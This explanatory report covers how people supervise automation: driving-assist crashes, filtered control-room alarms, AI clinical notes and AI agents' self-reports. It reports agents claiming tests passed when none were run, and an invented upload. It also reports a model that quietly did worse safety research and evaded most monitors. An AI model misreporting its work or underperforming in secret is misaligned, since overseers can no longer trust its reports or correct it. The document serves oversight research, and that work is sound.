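*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, examines a crash in San Antonio, Texas. On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at 74.7 mph on a motorway with its hands-free system, BlueCruise, in control. A Chevrolet ahead of it changed lanes quickly to avoid a Honda stopped in the centre lane. The Ford hit the Honda, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford recorded no braking or steering by either its driver or the automation before the impact.

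BlueCruise is partial automation, so the driver was responsible for watching the road, as the owner's manual clearly stated. The manual also stated that BlueCruise's adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed, "is not a crash warning or avoidance system", and mentioned that vehicles without tail lights are difficult to detect at night.

The manual left out a more specific limitation. Ford had designed the cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow down for a vehicle that the sensors had never detected moving. Signs and bridges can look like stationary vehicles to the sensors, and Ford wanted to avoid sudden, needless braking. Separate collision-warning and emergency-braking systems could respond to stationary vehicles, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect the emergency braking to activate in conditions like these. The manual did not mention this weakness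 with stationary vehicles either.

The cruise control might not brake for stopped traffic at motorway speeds, however clearly the sensors detected the vehicle, so a display of the sensors' moment-to-moment confidence would not necessarily have revealed this limitation. A driver would have needed a plain statement of it. It is impossible to know whether this driver would have acted on that statement.

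A camera also monitored the driver's eyes and triggered an alert after the driver had looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. At the Ford's speed, the car travelled 167 metres in that time. Even a brief glance at the road reset the timer. If half a second was enough, a driver could look away for four seconds at a time, or 89% of the journey, without ever getting an alert. The driver in San Antonio had repeatedly looked away with only minimal glances back. The NTSB concluded that the driver was distracted, probably by the navigation system, and had come to depend too much on the automation. It recommended that Ford's monitoring detect short distractions that add up over time.

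### Can any display make a disengaged driver ready?

The San Antonio crash gives reason for pessimism about takeover requests, since a car cannot request help with a hazard it has not recognised. Condon (2026), in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, reports that US regulators are investigating other crashes in which Tesla's system failed to alert drivers to take control in fog and poor visibility. Requests can also come too late for any words, sounds or vibrations to make a driver ready. In the road tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars gave a request only about half a second before they left their lane.

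The simulator results are more encouraging, with most drivers responding well within seven seconds, but they probably overestimate how well drivers would respond on the road. Participants usually know that something is likely to happen, and those in Kunze and colleagues' study had just practised for 30 to 40 minutes, including several emergency manoeuvres. A commuter who has used the system for a year without incident has had no such practice, and the out-of-the-loop problem suggests that both skill and awareness will have declined.

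The pessimistic view is therefore right about hazards that the car recognises at the last moment or not at all. For these, drivers have to be watching already, or the car has to cope alone. The view is too pessimistic about planned exits and conditions that worsen gradually, such as fog, where information can restore some of the driver's awareness before anything urgent happens.

The car can give the driver more time by slowing down. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres a second alerts the driver to take over seven seconds before it would reach an obstacle, and immediately starts braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared. A driver who takes five seconds to respond will then have 85 metres left instead of 60, and will be travelling at 20 metres a second. If the driver now brakes hard, the car will stop with 56 metres to spare. Without the gentle braking, the same hard braking would leave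 the car hitting the obstacle at 28 km/h. But every false alarm will also slow the car, which can endanger the traffic behind it.

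## Summaries for people who supervise more than they can read

Unlike a driver who takes over a car and deals with one hazard at a time, some supervisors have more events to watch than they could read about in a whole shift. A nuclear plant can have thousands of alarms, a doctor may take over a ward of patients with long records, and an engineer may leave AI agents working on hundreds of programming tasks overnight. These supervisors depend on a system that selects and condenses what they see. If it leaves out something important, they may have no reason to look for it.

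### Alarm filtering in control rooms

In 1979, more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the operators struggled to pick out the important ones. Some alarms were out of their direct view, and a single button silenced every sound and stopped every flashing light. *Alarms Within Advanced Display Systems* (Canchak, 1982) surveyed five advanced alarm-handling systems from industries with similar problems. Filtering and grouping alarms were early forms of automated summary.

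The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000) reports an experiment on such designs in a full-scale simulator in Norway. Six two-person crews of professional operators each went through 16 scenarios, half simple and half complex. One level of filtering removed nuisance alarms, which cut the total by about half. A stronger level also removed redundant alarms, which brought the reduction to about three-quarters. The filtered alarms either moved to a separate low-priority list or stayed hidden until an operator asked for them.

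Every crew detected the disturbances and handled them effectively. The alarm design had only modest effects on the plant, the operators' tasks, their workload and their situation awareness. The researchers concluded that the alarm systems were all reasonably good, and that operators made up for the differences by getting information from other displays. With only six crews, the experiment could also have missed moderate benefits.

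The operators clearly preferred the strongest filtering, and in 16 scenarios they identified no important information that it had removed. The filter might still hide something important during a disturbance its designers did not anticipate. The operators wanted the option to call up the hidden alarms to confirm what had happened.

Plant operators needed different displays at different times. Early in a disturbance, fixed alarm windows showed them at a glance which parts of the plant had a problem. Later, a list of messages helped them work out the order of events. When there were many alarms, they abandoned the list, partly because they disliked having alarms on pages they could not see.

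Grouping alarms may help most when people have more than they can handle. Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* describes a study in which students performed about equally well with one to ten alarms in ten minutes, but significantly worse with 20. At that rate, grouping the alarms by priority improved their performance by about 40%.

### What a clean summary leaves

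A summary works like a detector that misses the errors it leaves out. Suppose agents complete 1,000 runs overnight and 5% contain a serious error. The table shows how many of the runs with errors get a clean summary, meaning one that mentions no serious error. The calculation assumes that no summary reports an error that isn't there.

| Serious errors that the summaries mention | Clean summaries | Errors behind them | Chance that a clean summary hides an error |
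|---|---|---|---|
| All | 950 | 0 | 0% |
| 90% | 955 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 60% | 970 | 20 | 2% |
| None | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

If the summaries mention only 60% of the errors, they omit 20 of the 50. A clean summary is still right about 98% of the time (its negative predictive value), mainly because serious errors are rare.

Even these summaries help the engineer decide what to read. If the engineer has time to read 100 runs in full, choosing them at random would reveal about 5 errors. Reading the 30 runs with a reported error and 70 of the others would reveal about 31. The engineer would still be wrong to treat the remaining 900 runs as checked.

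Summaries can also report things that never happened. An invented problem wastes the supervisor's time, like a false alarm, but an invented success, such as a pass on a test that never ran, can make a faulty run look clean.

### What AI summaries leave out and invent

Much of the evidence on what summaries omit or invent comes from hospitals. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), Hartman, Zhang and colleagues trained a version of Llama 2 to write notes for patients moving from an emergency department to a ward. Three emergency physicians rated the AI's notes and physicians' own notes for 50 patients. On a five-point safety scale, with 5 meaning no risk, the AI's notes averaged 4.06 and the physicians' 4.50. The raters judged safety assuming nobody would correct the notes.

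Omissions and faulty logic caused most of the concern. In 150 ratings of the AI's notes, raters gave incompleteness a safety score of 2, one step less severe than life-threatening, 13 times and faulty logic that score 11 times. They never gave physicians' notes that score for either problem. Raters identified invented information in only five ratings, and thought it posed little or no risk.

Llama 2 is an old model that could read only a short text, so other software first selected sentences from the patient's record. Anything this software discarded could not appear in the note. Automatic quality scores also ranked the AI's notes above the physicians', the reverse of the human ranking.

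Error rates vary widely across later studies, partly because the studies count different things. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 565 notes by three commercial AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from consultations. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a verified failure, depending on the standard used. Omissions made up 23% of the errors, compared with 54% to 86% in other published audits. But 15.4% of notes contained omissions, close to the 18% in the only other study that counted by note.

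Two AI models tried to refute each of 5,898 candidate errors, and only 618 remained. Clinicians checked samples of these and upheld 32 out of 33. The remaining errors are therefore probably real, but a test this strict may also have rejected some real ones.

A hospital comparing products also needs to know whether a low error rate refers to sentences or whole notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which 1.47% of 12,999 sentences contained an invention and the omission rate was 3.45%. If inventions were independent, a 30-sentence note would have a 36% chance of containing at least one.

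AI summaries can be better than human ones. In a blinded comparison, *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, reviewers rated the AI's one-line summaries above physicians' for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. But UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that AI scribes' notes were consistently worse than clinicians', especially in thoroughness. This may be because the summaries condense facts already in a written record, while a scribe has to capture them from a conversation.

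Invented details in a summary can be hard to notice because they are plausible. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, an AI summary attributed an increase in a patient's diabetes medication to worsening control of the disease. The dose had gone up, but according to the record, this was because the patient had tolerated the lower dose. Checking only the dose would not have revealed the error.

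### How often readers notice

Human review can remove many errors. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The paper warns that omissions may be harder to find than other errors because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts, which found six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Of the six physicians who edited the draft with the invention, five removed it and the least experienced left it in. When the same physicians wrote notes by hand for the six cases with omissions, 58% of their notes left out the same item. The researchers take this as a sign that the items were not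 critical, but it could also mean that physicians tend to overlook the same things as the AI and would seldom correct such omissions in review.

Editing takes time, and a polished draft may discourage it. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that physicians in a clinic pilot changed a median of 9% of the words in 960 AI notes and left 15% of the notes unedited. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* reports that 5.3% of the 356 notes reviewers examined in the pilot contained an error that could cause serious or imminent harm if uncorrected. If physicians left these notes unedited as often as others, about one note in 125 would contain such an error and receive no edits. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different samples.

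A study of 100 hospital admissions suggests that some details invented by AI remain in summaries after physicians edit them. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, AI summaries needed less editing than physician-written ones. But senior physicians thought that, after editing, the AI summaries contained more invented details than the physician-written ones, though these were usually not severe. Editors had only ten minutes to read the record and three to make changes, so they may have left more errors than they would in normal practice. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that the study's lead author, William Small, wants users to know that AI can convince clinicians that a wrong summary is right.

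Planting errors on purpose gives a clearer measure, because the researchers know what readers should find. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues planted errors in suggested classifications of mammograms, a simpler kind of advice than a written draft. Twenty-seven radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers classified 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. The radiologists could see the original image, whereas someone reading a summary has to find the original record.

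### Checking the work of AI agents

People who supervise AI agents often intend to check the work. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), 11 of 16 participants said they double-checked AI calculations by hand. But a supervisor can check much of the work without examining the part that is wrong.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers supervise a coding agent as it wrote six short functions. Two functions were correct, two had a defect that an automatic check caught, and two had a silent defect that it missed. A pass gave the programmers a one-word summary to use when deciding whether to accept the code, and they knew that the check covered only basic functionality.

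The table follows the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result.

| What the programmer did | Number of defects |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic check | 65 |
| Examined a risk relevant to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Programmers fixed two more defects in other ways, for a total of 28 (39%). Many of the unsuccessful checks were too general. In one task, the agent had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

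Programmers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed it, against 5.8 minutes on the tasks where they didn't, though some of that extra time presumably went into the fixing.

Halfway through, the programmers learned how their first three solutions had done. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before this and 51% afterwards, while their confidence hardly changed. They checked about as often as before, but more of their checks revealed the defect. The feedback may have helped, but every participant received it, so practice could also explain the improvement.

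A visible failure may also make people more careful, at least briefly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the effect may fade more slowly than it appears to here.

### Step logs, links to evidence and requests for help

An agent's interface can show much more than pass or fail. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied what people need in order to find errors made by Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Magentic-UI shows its plan, a log of its steps with short progress summaries, and screenshots.

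In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a technology company used this interface while supervising several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed. Participants found the logs long and repetitive, and had trouble returning to a task after doing something else.

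The second study tested three shorter displays, again with 12 people. The percentages below are the share of correct judgements. "Insufficient information" counted as correct on tasks where it was a reasonable answer.

| Display | Agent's answer was wrong | Agent's answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Written account with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% |
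| List of requirements and assumptions, with links | 65% | 100% |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this judgement because its steps can look sensible even when one contains a wrong price. A list of assumptions points to specific choices that might be wrong. But each display was used with different tasks, and only two of the tasks had wrong answers, so the tasks may account for much of the difference between the displays.

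The third study was a fairer comparison. Twelve new participants used both the ordinary log and a version that listed requirements and assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. They judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the ordinary log and 37 of 48 with the new version. When they correctly identified an error, they took an average of 271 seconds with the ordinary log and 230 with the new version. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the ordinary log and 4.8 with the new version.

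The new version therefore made checking somewhat faster and gave people more false confidence, without clearly improving their accuracy. The check marks may have contributed to the false confidence because they relied on the agent's own account. If the agent's log wrongly stated that it had met a requirement, the interface still showed a green check mark beside it. Participants could search the web in both conditions, which may have hidden a benefit of the new version for people who would normally check less thoroughly.

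The agent can also ask for help with a choice. In the first study, only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, one of them because Magentic-UI asked about it. Participants wanted more questions like this, preferably grouped into a single interruption. An agent that asked about every choice would overburden its supervisor, much like an alarm with a very low threshold. It could instead ask about the choices most likely to change the result and list the others as assumptions.

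### When the supervised system writes its own summary

Many agents finish a task by writing a report on their own work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such reports with logs of what coding agents had done in 5,851 sessions with real developers. The software that runs the agent records these logs, so the agent does not write them.

A typical session contained 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about 9% of the actions. The rest did not necessarily matter, since a developer seldom needs to know about every file the agent opened. The reports were only slightly less complete in sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code, so a developer could not have used a report's completeness as a warning.

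Some claims had no support in the log. According to one report, all tests had passed, but the agent had only searched the test files, not run them. According to another, the agent had uploaded its changes, but the log contained no upload. Invented successes like these can make a faulty run look successful in a summary.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also examined whether reports follow the original plan when the agent has done something else. They sorted the steps into six broad types, such as reading and writing, and calculated

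drift towards the plan = share of the report found in the plan − share of the report found in the log

Both shares count only steps that appear in the same order. Reports drifted further towards the plan when the agent had departed further from it. This pattern comes partly from how drift is calculated. If the log contains every planned step in order, anything the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so drift cannot be positive. The result is a reason to compare a report with the log, but it is weak evidence that agents tend to change their accounts of what they did to match their plans.

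A more basic problem is that an agent may not recognise its own errors. Suppose it recognises two-thirds of them and reports 90% of those. It then reports 60% of all its errors, and about 2% of the reports that list no errors are for work that contains one. If the agent reported every error it recognised, that figure would fall only to 1.7%. A separate checker that caught half of the errors missing from the original reports would reduce it to about 1%.

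Self-reports are least useful when a system conceals poor work. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that automated monitors had mostly missed this. Supervisors of such a model would need evidence about the quality of its work that doesn't come from its own reports.

Another AI can provide some of that evidence, but it can miss errors too. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a small language model from 2025 judge whether the log supported each of 99 claims. A person found 63 of the claims unsupported, but the model caught only 26 of those, a hit rate of 41%. A stronger model might do better.

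A checker can also miss omissions because of the procedure it follows. One prompt in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) had an AI reviewer consider each item in a clinical note that was worded differently from the transcript. This procedure starts from the note, so the reviewer has nothing to compare when the note leaves out a symptom. To find omissions, a reviewer has to start from the transcript and check whether each important fact appears in the note.

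Monitoring the whole run gives a checker more evidence than the final report does. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after failures that its earlier tests had not captured. The company added monitoring of whole runs and gave users more visibility and control before restoring limited access.

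### What makes a summary checkable

A supervisor can check a claim quickly if it links to the right evidence. This is the log entry for an action, such as editing a file, and the test run and its result for an outcome, such as "all tests pass". Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that interfaces mark claimed outcomes that no action in the log verifies. This would spare the supervisor a long search, but they did not test the idea with users.

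Links cannot reveal an omission, because there is no claim to attach them to. To find omissions, the supervisor needs a list of what the summary should cover, drawn from a source other than the summary. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that scribes most often left out patients' social and psychological circumstances, normal findings and symptoms that patients reported. A form with a required field for each would make a gap visible. For a coding task, the list could contain the customer's requirements and show which ones no test has covered.

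It also helps to copy important facts directly from the record. In Hartman and colleagues' system, fixed rules supplied the laboratory results, vital signs and medications, while the language model wrote the parts that needed condensing. The rules can leave things out too, but an engineer can inspect them and test them on old records.

There is still little evidence that these features help people find errors. The interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested had both links and a list of requirements, yet accuracy hardly changed. A better version might show a check mark only when something other than the agent's own account confirms the result, and "not checked" otherwise. A supervisor who doubts a summary also needs the full record, just as the control-room operators wanted to see hidden alarms on request.

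Someone also has to read some of the runs with clean summaries in full, to measure how often those summaries omit errors. A small sample can mislead. If 2% of clean summaries omit a serious error, a supervisor who reads 100 of these runs still has a 13% chance of finding no serious errors. With 300 runs, the chance falls to about 0.2%. The runs should be chosen at random, because a supervisor who reads only the ones that look suspicious will learn little about the ones that look fine.
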